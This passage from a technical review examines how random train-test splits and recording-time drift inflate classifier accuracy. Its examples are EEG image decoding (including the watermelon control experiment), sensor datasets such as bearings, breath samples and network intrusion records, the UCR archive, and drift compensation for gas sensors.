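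Another of their experiments weakens the case for pooling. They added a regular pattern over time to their recordings to imitate severe drift. Pooling then reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on the block recordings from 66.8% to 8.7%, as expected, but raised EEG-ChannelNet's from 80.3% to 91.6%. Pooling therefore does not protect EEG-ChannelNet, which produced the 48.8%, from drift. The network's improvement with pooling in the table is not evidence that it had found a response to the pictures.

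Finally, Palazzo and colleagues object to showing the pictures in random order. Recognising an object takes several hundred milliseconds, so when pictures of different classes follow each other every half second, the response to one overlaps with the response to the next. People shown 50 dogs in a row also notice that they are looking at dogs, whereas an inattentive person watching a random sequence may never think about classes. They say a fair test would put blank intervals of varying length between the pictures. They think chance accuracy in random order shows that the design suppressed the response, and they got chance accuracy too when they tried it. They concede that both groups' experiments were small and that the question needs more work.

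### Ten watermelons

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used watermelons instead of people, so the recordings contained no brain signals. They fitted a 64-electrode cap to each of ten watermelons and recorded for more than an hour. They then cut the recordings to match the 2017 layout of 40 blocks of 25 seconds, with ten-second gaps between blocks and 50 half-second windows in each block, and gave each block a class label. They split the windows at random, using 80% for training. A small convolutional network predicted the labels of the test windows with 88.8% accuracy.

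The explanation uses three quantities: x is a window of EEG, y is the class, and z is the block the window comes from. By the rules of probability,

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,z) · p(z|x) dz

To find the probability of a class, the classifier can consider every block the window might have come from, and weight the probability of the class in that block by the probability of the block. A watermelon sees nothing, so once the block is known, the window adds no information about the class. Then p(y|x,z) is the same as p(y|z), and the formula becomes

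p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) · p(z|x) dz

With a finite number of blocks, the integral is a sum. Suppose a window comes from block 7 with probability 0.7, from block 8 with probability 0.2 and from block 21 with probability 0.1. If blocks 7 and 21 have label A and block 8 has label B, the probability of A is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The classifier needs only to recognise blocks, which drift makes easy, and to store their labels. In the 40-class layout each class has one block, so recognising the block identifies the class.

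The formula also predicts that accuracy will fall to chance when a whole block is missing from the training data. The classifier has never learned p(y|z) for that block, so it can only match the window to some other block, whose label is unrelated to the right one. This can't be tested within one watermelon in the 40-class layout, because removing a block removes its class. Xu and colleagues therefore used two other layouts, copied from well-known experiments, in which each label has several blocks. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 24.7% in a layout for recognising four emotions, where chance is 25%, and from 82.7% to 50.0%, exactly chance, in a layout for telling whether someone is listening to a voice on the left or the right. For the 40 classes, they held out whole watermelons instead and got 2.46%.

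Xu and colleagues repeated the same steps on EEG from ten people who had listened to speech and seen none of the photographs. The 40-class score was 69.8%, but it fell to 2.7% on people left out of training.

Several of these results bear on the reply. Inattention can't explain why recordings from watermelons drift. Pooling doesn't remove the effect either. When Xu and colleagues trained one network on several watermelons together, it still scored 80.6% on other windows from the same watermelons. High frequencies evidently carry information about the block as well. In the band from 55 to 95 Hz, where EEG-ChannelNet had reached 48.8%, the scores were 42.2% for the watermelons and 61.6% for people listening to speech. The size of a fast oscillation can change slowly, and Xu and colleagues found correlations of this kind across the whole frequency range in the human recordings. In the watermelons,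 the correlations were mainly below 8 Hz and around the 50 Hz of the mains supply, and lasted more than 500 seconds.

They also ran a version of the blank-screen test and got the opposite result. They left six of the 40 classes out of training and had the network assign them to the other 34. When the six were the first in the recording, the network assigned 69.6% of watermelon windows and 77.0% of human windows to the seventh class, the nearest in time of the 34. Guessing would give about 3%. These data had not gone through the filter that Palazzo and colleagues applied, which may explain the difference.

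Xu and colleagues also used the watermelon signals as input to an image generator. A separate image classifier, choosing among 50 candidate classes, picked the right class for 26.8% of the generated pictures, compared with 2% expected by chance.

The 2017 recordings may still contain a response to the photographs. The watermelon result shows that a classifier can score highly without one. Xu and colleagues also cut their blocks from long, continuous recordings, so they did not reproduce the short sessions and rests used in 2017.

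### What larger random-order recordings contain

If random order weakens the response without removing it, a much larger dataset should make the remaining response detectable. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from one man who viewed 40,000 photographs in ten sessions over about half a year. There were 1,000 photographs from each of 40 classes, 20 times as many per class as in the earlier experiments. Every run of 400 contained ten photographs of each class in random order, so recording time did not reveal the class, and the data could safely be split at random into training and test sets.

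The design addresses some of the objections in the reply. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a second of blank screen, so responses overlapped less. The man took breaks about every three runs. The average response to the pictures was visible in all 100 runs, which suggests that he was watching. But the runs still lasted 20 minutes, and the blanks did not vary in length.

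The best of eight classifiers scored 7.0%. The others included three from the dispute, the 2017 network (2.2%), EEG-ChannelNet (2.5%) and Li's convolutional network (5.1%). The best score stopped improving at about half of the data, so more of the same recordings would probably not have helped these classifiers. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that "the EEG signal encodes a clock", which a classifier will use whenever class and recording time are correlated. They also called the task infeasible with the standard methods of the time.

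That was too pessimistic about EEG in general. Many researchers now use THINGS-EEG2, a public dataset in which volunteers saw a rapid stream of pictures in random order. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), none of its 200 test objects are among the 1,654 training objects, and each test picture appeared 80 times so that researchers can average out the noise. The usual task is to identify which of the 200 test pictures a person saw, which is easier from an average than from a single presentation. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) presents a model that works without averaging. On two datasets with different presentation rates, it is more accurate on single presentations than every published model it was compared with.

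The same paper partly supports Palazzo and colleagues, whose reply said that responses to successive pictures overlap. In fast presentation, a single window contains readable traces of five pictures: the current one, the one before and the next three. Because the responses remain readable despite the overlap, showing the pictures in random order does not erase them.

Even when pictures are shown in random order, accuracy can be too high if the same pictures appear in training and test. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024) used recordings of ten people who saw each of 72 pictures 72 times. It sorted the pictures into 12 meaningless groups, each with one picture from every real category, such as faces, animal bodies and fruit. Guessing gives 8.3%, but the best network scored 16.7% because it had learned to recognise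 individual pictures and link them to their groups. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) found this fault in 18 of 19 papers that had used the dataset, and estimated that the accuracies were 4.46% to 7.42% too high. A grouped split, which keeps all responses to one picture together, prevents this. The result with meaningless groups is also good evidence that EEG carries some information about what a person sees, because the pictures came in random order and recording time could not have produced it.

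### Later tests that separate training from test data in time

Some researchers kept the blocks and changed the split. For *EEG-ImageNet* (2024), Zhu, Ai and colleagues recorded 16 people viewing 80 classes of photographs in blocks of 50, one class per block. They trained on the first 30 photographs of each block and tested on the last 20. Their best network averaged 40.5%, where chance is 1.25%. But the 20 test photographs take only ten seconds and directly follow training photographs with the same label, and Zhu and colleagues say that they could not eliminate the effect of time. *Autoregressive Visual Decoding from EEG Signals* (2026) uses the same split for eight of these people, and two standard networks in its comparison score between 9.7% and 30.1%, depending on the person. As with the two gases, no cutoff within a block can separate the class from the time of recording.

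A classifier's mistakes can show whether it relies on recording time. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which volunteers wrote all copies of one letter in a block. The classifier mostly confused letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters that the hand forms in similar ways. If the volunteers wrote the letters in alphabetical order, a classifier that relied on recording time would make the same kind of mistakes.

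Studies of attention to speech have measured this effect in people. A listener hears two voices, and the classifier has to work out from the EEG which one they are attending to. *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that accuracy is 16.7 to 31.5 points higher when windows from the same trial are in both the training and test sets than when each trial is in only one. One of the datasets shows no measurable link between the EEG and the sound, so its high score can only come from how the data were split. Using the same stories in training and test added at most 2.0 points.

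Separating training and test data in time can also have little effect on accuracy. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) covers 23 tasks recorded with near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain instead of voltage. Splitting each person's trials into five consecutive stretches, instead of shuffling them, lowered the average accuracy from 59.9% to 58.6%, and most of the loss came from four tasks. The extent to which classifiers rely on recording time therefore varies between brain-activity datasets, and a builder has to check each one.

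Factors other than recording time can also produce spurious scores. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested classifiers on new people who imagined saying words or single speech sounds. One apparent success, 2.9 points above chance, disappeared when the test used only the single sounds. The classifier had been detecting whether the prompt was a word or a sound, which is easy to tell from EEG.

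In line with the critics, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting by block, session or person and never by shuffled trial. Practice has changed less, and *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the 2017 recordings among the most widely used benchmarks for generating images from EEG. *Brain-Gen* (2025) uses them unfiltered and with the original splits. To prevent leakage, it cuts the windows separately within the training and test sets, but both sets still contain data from the same blocks. The review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) warns that studies of imagined pictures run the same risk when they record one class at a time.

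### An experiment that could settle it

Palazzo and colleagues still have to explain why classifiers using their preferred frequency band score nearly as well on recordings from watermelons, and why classifiers trained on meaningless block labels beat chance on the group's own recordings. They also have to explain why classifiers fail on new people. If pooling data from several people leads a network to learn features that people share, it should beat chance on someone outside the training data, but Li's classifiers did not do so on the 2017 data. However, the networks in that test used unfiltered data and may have learned the drift because it was easier, so the test is worth repeating at 55 to 95 Hz.

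Li and colleagues still have to explain the blank-screen results, and why drift was so much stronger in their recordings than in those of Palazzo and colleagues. Their chance result on 2,000 random-order photographs is also weaker evidence than it first seemed, because Ahmed and colleagues found a small response once they had enough data. But that response gave at most 7.0% accuracy, far below 48.8%. Unless showing pictures in blocks greatly strengthens the response, most of the 48.8% probably comes from the classifier recognising recording time.

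The missing experiment is the one Li and colleagues ran on a single volunteer, repeated under the conditions that Palazzo and colleagues ask for:

1. Ten people see the 40 classes in blocks, ten classes per session, with rests and an eye tracker as in 2017.
2. Each person goes through the series three times, with new photographs and a fresh random order of classes each time.
3. The researchers keep only 55 to 95 Hz, train one network on two runs from all ten people, and test it on the third.
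4. The same people also see photographs in random order, with blanks of varying length between them, for the same total time.

If the 2020 network had learned the brain's response to pictures, its accuracy on the third run should stay far above chance, though perhaps below 48.8% because the brain and the electrodes change between runs. If it had learned the time of recording, accuracy should fall to chance, about 2.5%. Windows in one block tend to be right or wrong together, so the cautious sample size is 400 test blocks, not 20,000 windows. That gives a standard error of 0.8 points around chance, before allowing for differences between people, so even a small effect would be clear. The fourth step would show whether random order weakens the brain's response, since both designs would have the same volunteers and the same amount of data.

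## How much accuracy random splits add

Unlike the 2017 EEG recordings, most sensor datasets include examples of each class from several days, people or devices. Researchers can therefore test the same kind of classifier on the same data with both a random split and a separated split, which keeps whole days, people, sessions or components out of training. In the comparisons below, the random split adds from zero to more than 30 percentage points of accuracy.

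### One task, two scores

The figures for activity recognition come from the smart home and body-worn sensors that Tello and colleagues studied. Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected one breath sample from each of 1,234 people at two clinics for *Breath-Dx* and passed it through a 17-sensor electronic nose. For each of eight diseases, they trained classifiers to tell its patients from everyone else, and they did the same for healthy volunteers. Their separated split held out whole weeks of a 13-week campaign.

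Network traffic drifts in a similar way to sensor data as websites, apps and servers change. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, used three neural networks pretrained on unlabelled traffic to sort encrypted internet connections into five kinds of service, such as media and background updates. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, looked for attacks in 3.6 million records of connections on a network of internet-connected devices. Most of the records came from 126 capture sessions, and the rest were harmless background traffic.

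Some systems recognise people's activities from the way their movements disturb the Wi-Fi signals in a room. In *Exposing the CSI*, Cominelli, Gringoli and Restuccia (2023) tested one such system with three people in three rooms. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) summarises an earlier comparison by Abburi and colleagues on vibration data from damaged bearings.

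| Study | Field and data | Classifier | Measure | Random split | Separated split | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tello and colleagues | Activities in one smart home | Random forest | Balanced accuracy | 92.9% | 60.1% | Whole days |
| Tello and colleagues | Body-worn sensors, 9 people | Graph neural network | Balanced accuracy | 90.9% | 85.5% | Two people |
| Tello and colleagues | Body-worn sensors, 10 people | Graph neural network | Balanced accuracy | 97.6% | 85.5% | Two people |
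| Poddiakov and colleagues | Breath, lung cancer | Ensemble of deep networks | AUC | 0.812 | 0.746 | Three weeks |
| Poddiakov and colleagues | Breath, hepatitis | Boosted decision trees | AUC | 0.751 | 0.698 | Three weeks |
| Poddiakov and colleagues | Breath, chronic obstructive lung disease | Graph neural network | AUC | 0.831 | 0.767 | Four weeks |
| Poddiakov and colleagues | Breath, healthy people | Convolutional network | AUC | 0.674 | 0.600 | Three weeks |
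| Liu and colleagues | Encrypted network traffic | Three pretrained networks | Macro-F1 | Above 90% | About 75% | Later period |
| Roy and Minu | Attacks on connected devices | Boosted decision trees | Macro-F1 | 88.0% | 88.4% | Capture sessions |
| Roy and Minu | Attacks on connected devices | Boosted decision trees | Attack recall | 93.5% | 80.6% | Capture sessions |
| Cominelli and colleagues | Wi-Fi sensing, five activities | Convolutional network | Accuracy | Almost 90% at best (same person and room, not a random split) | Slightly above chance at best | A room |
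| Rosa and colleagues | Bearing vibration | Naive Bayes | Accuracy | 85.8% | 69.5% | Damaged bearings |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The drops are not directly comparable because the measures differ. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the lung cancer classifier's fall from 0.812 to 0.746 removes about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The smart-home classifier would average 6.25% by guessing among its 16 activities, so its fall removes 38% of its advantage.

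### Weeks, sessions and rooms

The random split gave the breath classifiers training samples from the same weeks as the test samples. Near-copies can't explain the drop in the breath scores, because each person gave only one sample. Poddiakov and colleagues trained a program to estimate the day of measurement, from 1 to 71, from the sensor readings alone, and its median error was two to three days. The mix of patients also changed over the campaign. In the last two weeks the team recorded only tuberculosis patients and healthy people, at the second clinic. A classifier that can date a sample can therefore guess some diagnoses without detecting any disease.

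Poddiakov and colleagues found an average drop of 0.05 to 0.12 across all methods and diseases, but their design could understate the effect of drift in use. The held-out weeks come from different parts of the campaign, for instance weeks 8 to 10 for lung cancer and weeks 1 to 3 for diabetes, so the classifiers also trained on data recorded after the test weeks, which a device in use would not have. For lung cancer, hepatitis and chronic obstructive lung disease, the table lists the classifiers that scored best on the held-out weeks, out of many that the team tried. This selection raises the held-out scores and shrinks the measured drop.

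Holding out weeks leaves other shortcuts in place. A classifier given only a person's age and gender reached an AUC of 0.729 for lung cancer, close to the 0.746 of the best breath classifier. The patients in the held-out weeks are also older than the other participants, so testing on those weeks gives the false confidence that Max Little warned of.

Liu and colleagues trained on traffic captured before 6 May 2021 and tested on traffic from that day onwards. They kept only the 89 of 120 applications that had enough data in both periods, so the drop of about 15 points does not come from applications missing from the training data. For all five services, the technical fields that accompany the encrypted content differed more between training and test data with the split by date than with the random split. When the team kept the pretrained part of each network fixed and trained only the final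 classification stage, macro-F1 on the later traffic was between 20% and 50%. That comparison doesn't include a random split with the pretrained part fixed, so it is unclear how much of this second drop comes from time.

In intrusion detection, Roy and Minu's classifier found 93.5% of the attacks with a random split and 80.6% when whole capture sessions were held out of training. Macro-F1 hardly differed because the random split also produced more false alarms. When they gave the classifier only features of each connection's behaviour, such as its length, volume and timing, the random split had the lower macro-F1, 88.7% against 92.6%, because only 73% of its alarms were correct, compared with 87% when sessions were held out.

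These differences in macro-F1 mean little, because when Roy and Minu repeated the test with three choices of held-out sessions, the score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points with all the features and 8.2 points with behaviour alone. Random splits appear to add 13 points to recall but to make no difference to macro-F1, so a builder who looked at only one of these measures could misjudge their effect.

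Holding out sessions also failed to expose a fault in these recordings. The experimenters had recorded each kind of attack in a separate period, so the time of a connection was a clue to the attack. When Roy and Minu added that time to the features describing each connection's behaviour, macro-F1 with held-out sessions rose from 92.6% to 99.3%, because the held-out sessions of each attack came from the same period as its training sessions. The random split gave 99.6%. The two splits nearly agree, but their scores don't predict how well the classifier would perform on attacks from other dates.

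Addresses cause a similar problem. Excluding one kind of attack that reroutes other devices' traffic, 99.5% of the attack connections came from a single machine. Three of the four classifiers found 27.8% of the hidden signals that an infected device sends to its controller when they could use addresses and other identifying details, but all four found none when they could use only behaviour.

The Wi-Fi experiment helps separate the effects of time, person and room. Cominelli and colleagues tested SHARP, which its developers had described as independent of the person and the room. Its accuracy was lower on a different person in the same room than on the person who had supplied the training data. It fell by about as much when the original person repeated the activities a few hours or a day later, with the equipment untouched. The apparent difference between people may therefore be largely a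 difference between sessions, though three people are too few to be sure.

SHARP did much worse in a new room, only slightly better than guessing even in the best cases. Its developers had tested it in rooms of about the same size, whereas Cominelli and colleagues used a laboratory, a cluttered office and a large hall. In the silver mine, too, the score depended heavily on which data the researchers held out.

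### Dependent test sets in a standard archive

Many researchers download data that somebody else has already split into training and test sets. The UCR archive, which contains 128 datasets, is the standard benchmark for programs that classify time series. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced each dataset back to the study that produced it. In 41 of the 128, the test set is not independent of the training set. Another 65 lack the information needed to check whether the two sets share people or sessions, so 41 is a lower bound.

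In 17 of the 41 datasets, at least one test series is an exact duplicate of a training series. These duplicates make up 37% of the test set in a dataset of household power consumption, 16% in one of crops seen by satellite and 13% in one of worm movements. A classifier that copies the right label for every duplicate and gets 80% of the other series right would score 87.4% on the power data and 83.3% on the crop data. Swelam and colleagues removed the duplicates from the training sets and retrained a fast standard classifier, and its accuracy fell on several datasets.

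The other 24 share people or other sources between the training and test sets in a way that doesn't suit the task. Under the rules Swelam and colleagues use, a classifier that recognises movements needs a test on new people, and one that recognises people needs a test on new recordings of the people it knows. The archive breaks both rules with one set of muscle recordings from five people. In the version for recognising grasps, all five people are in both sets. In the version for recognising people, each person had only one recording session, and the archive divides the repetitions from that session between the two sets. A classifier can then succeed by recognising the session, as with the radios that nobody restarted.

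A better split would not fix every dataset. Swelam and colleagues judge that 52 of the 128 do not pose a real prediction problem. One contains a single person's heartbeats, and the correct answer is which of two dates they were recorded on. Another comes from a study that measured airway pressure in bleeding pigs to see whether it could reveal the bleeding, but the task in the archive is to say which of 52 pigs a recording came from. A high score on that task is evidence that individual animals are easy to recognise, and recognising individuals is what makes random splits misleading elsewhere.

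### Leakage or less varied training data

A separated split prevents the classifier from recognising the test people or components, but it also removes their data from training. Critics of strict splits suspect that this missing data causes much of the drop in score. If so, the lower score mostly reflects a poorer classifier, and the random-split score may be closer to the true accuracy than it seems.

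This problem is clear in research on bearings. A rolling bearing has balls running between an inner and an outer ring, and damage to each part changes the vibration differently. The most popular public recordings come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), where experimenters cut small pits of fixed sizes into bearings and ran each bearing under four motor loads. Many later studies trained on some loads and tested on others, which puts every bearing in both sets.

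According to Rosa and colleagues, Hendriks and colleagues split the same recordings by the size of the pits instead. Each combination of size, damaged part and position in the motor belongs to a different bearing, so no damaged bearing was in both the training and test sets. Accuracy over seven classes fell from 95% to 53%. However, the classifiers trained on damage of one size and had to recognise two others. Rosa and colleagues object that faults of various sizes occur in practice, so a realistic training set should contain several. The drop of 42 points therefore reflects a less varied training set and a harder test as well as the removal of leaked information. One pair of healthy bearings remained in both sets, which made the drop smaller.

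### A fixed classifier and a changing test set

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed the effect of training variety by training a classifier once and scoring it on several test sets, some from bearings it had trained on and some from new bearings. A poorer training set therefore can't explain a difference between the scores.

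The first test was a simulation with a known best possible accuracy. It had 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features averaged 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one. Each bearing also had one feature of its own, which averaged 8 for that bearing and gave no information about faults in other bearings. All features had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the three useful features reduces that standard deviation to 1/√3, or 0.58. The best threshold, 0.75, is then 1.3 standard deviations from either average, so the best possible accuracy is 90.3%.

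On new samples from bearings in the training set, a simple linear classifier scored above 90.3%, a limit it could exceed only by recognising individual bearings. On new bearings it stayed below that limit. The gap between known and new bearings narrowed as the number of training bearings grew, much as the shuffled-diagnosis scores in the Parkinson's recordings fell with more participants.

For the real recordings they used a convolutional network that took one second of vibration at a time. Its input was either the raw signal, the signal's frequency spectrum, or the spectrum of its envelope, the slowly changing outline of the vibration in which repeated impacts stand out. The network gave a separate yes-or-no answer for each type of fault, and the score is the AUC averaged over the types. The settings were the same throughout, with no tuning. There were three datasets:

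- **University of Ottawa.** The experimenters recorded 20 bearings three times each: healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. The network trained on the first 80% of the healthy and slightly damaged recordings from 12 bearings.
- **Paderborn University.** Vieira and colleagues used 17 bearings, some healthy and the others damaged in accelerated wear tests. Each ran under four combinations of speed and load, with 20 recordings per combination. The network trained on the first 75% of 15 recordings from each of three combinations.
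- **CWRU.** The network trained on only three recordings, one each of a damaged inner ring, outer ring and ball, with the same pit size and the same load.

| Dataset | Input | New bearings | Known bearings, changed condition | Unused ends of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Raw signal | 0.873 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Ottawa | Spectrum | 0.902 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Ottawa | Envelope spectrum | 0.873 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
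| Paderborn | Raw signal | 0.543 | 0.869 | 0.986 |
| Paderborn | Spectrum | 0.613 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Paderborn | Envelope spectrum | 0.770 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| CWRU | Raw signal | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CWRU | Spectrum | 0.643 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CWRU | Envelope spectrum | 0.639 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The changed condition was worse damage in the Ottawa data, a new combination of speed and load in the Paderborn data, and a different load in the CWRU data. Every classifier scored close to 1 when trained on the beginnings of recordings and tested on their ends, even though no test window overlapped a training window. This agrees with the finding in activity recognition that removing the overlap between windows is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

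Vieira and colleagues also used the Paderborn data to test known bearings on repeat recordings under a familiar combination of speed and load. On the raw signal, the AUC was again 0.986. It fell to 0.869 under an unfamiliar combination and to 0.543, little better than guessing, on new bearings. The change of conditions lowered the AUC by about 0.12, and the change of bearings lowered it by a further 0.33. Splitting by operating condition, which many papers present as a demanding test, leaves most of the inflation in these scores.

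The effect was much smaller in the Ottawa data, where known bearings with worse damage added only 0.03 to 0.07. One reason is that badly damaged bearings make up a third of the test recordings, so at least two thirds still came from new bearings. Each bearing also appears both healthy and damaged, which probably reduced the effect further. Recognising a bearing therefore does not show whether it has a fault, although it does rule out the types of fault that bearing never had.

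The CWRU result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. After training on three recordings, the network recognised the same three bearings almost perfectly under other loads. But the new bearings also had pits of other sizes, so the gap of about 0.36 may partly reflect difficulty in recognising unfamiliar damage. Vieira and colleagues examined the internal features that most influenced the network's decisions. These were similar for all recordings of one bearing but often differed between bearings with the same type of fault, though the pattern was less clear for damaged balls.

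All the differences were statistically significant, most with p-values below 0.001, but the p-values overstate the certainty because the runs reuse the same few bearings. Vieira and colleagues split the Ottawa data 20 times using the same 20 bearings, and the Paderborn data 20 times using the same 17. The 12 CWRU runs all come from nine damaged bearings. The gaps at Paderborn and CWRU are large enough to remain convincing despite this, but the gaps of 0.03 to 0.07 at Ottawa could change with another set of bearings.

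### What the bearing test leaves open

The same classifier is far more accurate on bearings it was trained on than on new ones. This comparison doesn't measure how accurate a finished product would be, because a builder will normally train the final version on all the available bearings, including those used for testing.

Suppose there are five bearings of each kind. With a random split, the classifier trains on data from all five and scores 99%. With a grouped split, it trains on three and scores 70% on the other two. If a classifier trained on all five would score 78% on a sixth bearing, the random split overstates its accuracy by 21 points because the test bearings were also in the training data, and the grouped split understates it by 8 points because the classifier trained on fewer bearings.

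Vieira and colleagues also tested whether training on more bearings improves accuracy on new ones. With the Ottawa data, they trained on one, two, three or four bearings per fault type and held out the rest. They adjusted the number of passes through the data so that every network processed about the same number of examples, for instance 600 passes through 36 recordings or 900 passes through 24. The average score on new bearings rose with each added bearing. It also rose with more bearings in the Paderborn and CWRU datasets and in one from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST). So the critics are right that a grouped split can understate accuracy by training on fewer components. A builder can reduce this effect by holding out one component of each kind at a time, and can plot the score against the number of training components to see whether it is still rising.

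The same effect probably accounts for some of the drop on body-worn sensors. Tello and colleagues trained their final classifiers on seven of nine people and eight of ten, so the classifiers lacked data from about a fifth of the people included in the random split. Saeb and colleagues found that the error rate on new people fell as they added people to their smartphone dataset. When the split is by date, the missing variety reflects real use. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on older traffic had no examples of newer traffic, and neither would any classifier on the day it went into service.

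To estimate performance on new bearings, Vieira and colleagues also tuned several classifiers, held out whole bearings and averaged the scores over 100 splits. The best average AUC was 0.93 for the Ottawa data, 0.80 for Paderborn, 0.85 for CWRU and 0.81 for HUST, which has 33 bearings. They report no HUST scores on known bearings, so the HUST result can't be used to estimate the gap between known and new bearings.

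In a factory, classifiers with these scores would raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the faults of a given type, the best Ottawa classifier raises a false alarm for about 7% of the windows without a damaged inner ring and 46% of those without a damaged cage, the part that keeps the balls apart. For Paderborn, the rates are 24% for the inner ring and 60% for the outer ring.

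Some published results contradict the low Paderborn scores. The researchers who published the dataset reported 98.3% accuracy on bearings held out from training, and at least two later studies that apparently also held out bearings reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues followed the published descriptions but could not reproduce the results. Until somebody explains the difference, the Paderborn gap is less certain than the table suggests.

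### Flawed splits in published bearing studies

Vieira and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of how bearing researchers test their classifiers. One covered studies from 2008 to 2020 and found that nearly all had designs open to this bias, including 40 of the 41 that used the CWRU recordings. The other found that six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 had split their data rigorously.

To update the count, they searched the journal *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing* for papers from 2025 and found 195. They drew ten at random from those that trained and tested on a single dataset, and added eight from other journals. Of the 18 papers, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Five reported scores of 100%, and the lowest score was above 94%. None of the papers described holding out whole bearings, though the sample is small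 and the eight added papers were not drawn at random.

Holding out whole bearings is the right test for a monitor that has to keep working after mechanics replace them. Factories often don't record which bearing is which, because they organise their data by sensor. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors instead. Holding out groups of nearby sensors, or entire machines, is safer, because a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings.

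Recognising a bearing doesn't help a monitor that follows that one bearing throughout its life. The monitor learns what the bearing sounds like while healthy and has to detect when that changes, so the label it learned for the bearing, "healthy", is wrong once the bearing is damaged. Vieira and colleagues therefore don't count it as leakage when the same bearing is in the training and test sets with different labels, and they regard this as a harder test.

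## Whether adaptation recovers the lost accuracy

Strict tests show how much accuracy a shift costs, and adaptation is meant to win it back. To measure how much comes back, a researcher needs three scores on the same shifted data: one for the unchanged classifier, one for the adapted classifier, and a ceiling, which is the score of a classifier trained on labelled examples of the shifted data. The recovered share is

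(adapted − unchanged) / (ceiling − unchanged)

If the unchanged classifier scores 50%, the adapted one scores 59% and the ceiling is 98%, adaptation recovers 9 of the 48 lost percentage points, or 19%. The same result is an 18% relative improvement, because 59 is 1.18 times 50, but that figure doesn't show that most of the loss remains.

### Ten batches of gas measurements

Much of the evidence on drifting gas sensors comes from one dataset, published with a 2012 paper by Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*. It contains 13,910 measurements, taken over 36 months by exposing the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases. The 2013 wind-tunnel dataset, in which Dennler and colleagues found gases recorded in separate batches, is a different one.

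*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes measurements that each took 350 seconds: 50 in clean air, 100 with the gas and 200 for recovery. Each measurement produced 128 numbers, eight features per sensor. The researchers grouped the months into ten batches of very unequal size. The table lists the batches and the accuracy of three classifiers on each later batch.

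| Batch | Months | Measurements | Of toluene | 2012 ensemble, trained on batches 1 and 2 | Rebuilt ensemble, trained on all earlier batches | Single network, trained on all earlier batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 | | | |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 | | | |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 | 87.8% | 69.8% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 | 90.6% | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 | 72.1% | 63.1% | 97.4% |
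| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 | 44.5% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 | 42.5% | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 | 29.9% | 93.4% | 83.9% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 | 59.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 | 39.7% | 55.1% | 73.7% |

The last two columns leave toluene out. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) reports ten-fold cross-validation accuracy between 98.9% and 100% within each of the first nine batches. Those figures are a generous upper limit because they come from random splits. The files give the batch of each measurement but not its time, so nobody can repeat Dennler's check on them.

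Vergara and colleagues built an ensemble by training one classifier on each batch and combining their outputs by vote. They concluded that the ensemble coped well with drift and outperformed the methods they compared it with. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) lists its scores after training on the first two batches (fifth column of the table). The ensemble's accuracy still fell to 39.7% by month 36, where guessing would give 16.7%.

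Ageing can't explain all of that fall. The first two batches contain only 79 measurements of toluene, nearly all from the first two months. The gas is then absent for half a year before making up a fifth of batch 6, where the ensemble's accuracy drops from 72.1% to 44.5%. Toluene makes up 2% of batches 1 to 5 and 17% of batches 6 to 10, so the dataset combines drift with a strong label shift, and a method that handles only one will look worse than it is.

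Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, removed toluene from the data and rebuilt the ensemble. For each batch, they trained on all the earlier ones and weighted each member's vote by its accuracy on the newest labelled batch. The ensemble's accuracy averaged 76.4% over batches 3 to 10. An ordinary neural network trained on all the earlier batches pooled averaged 86.9%. A version that also received a sequence of labelled examples from earlier batches, as a clue to the sensors' current state, averaged 88.2%.

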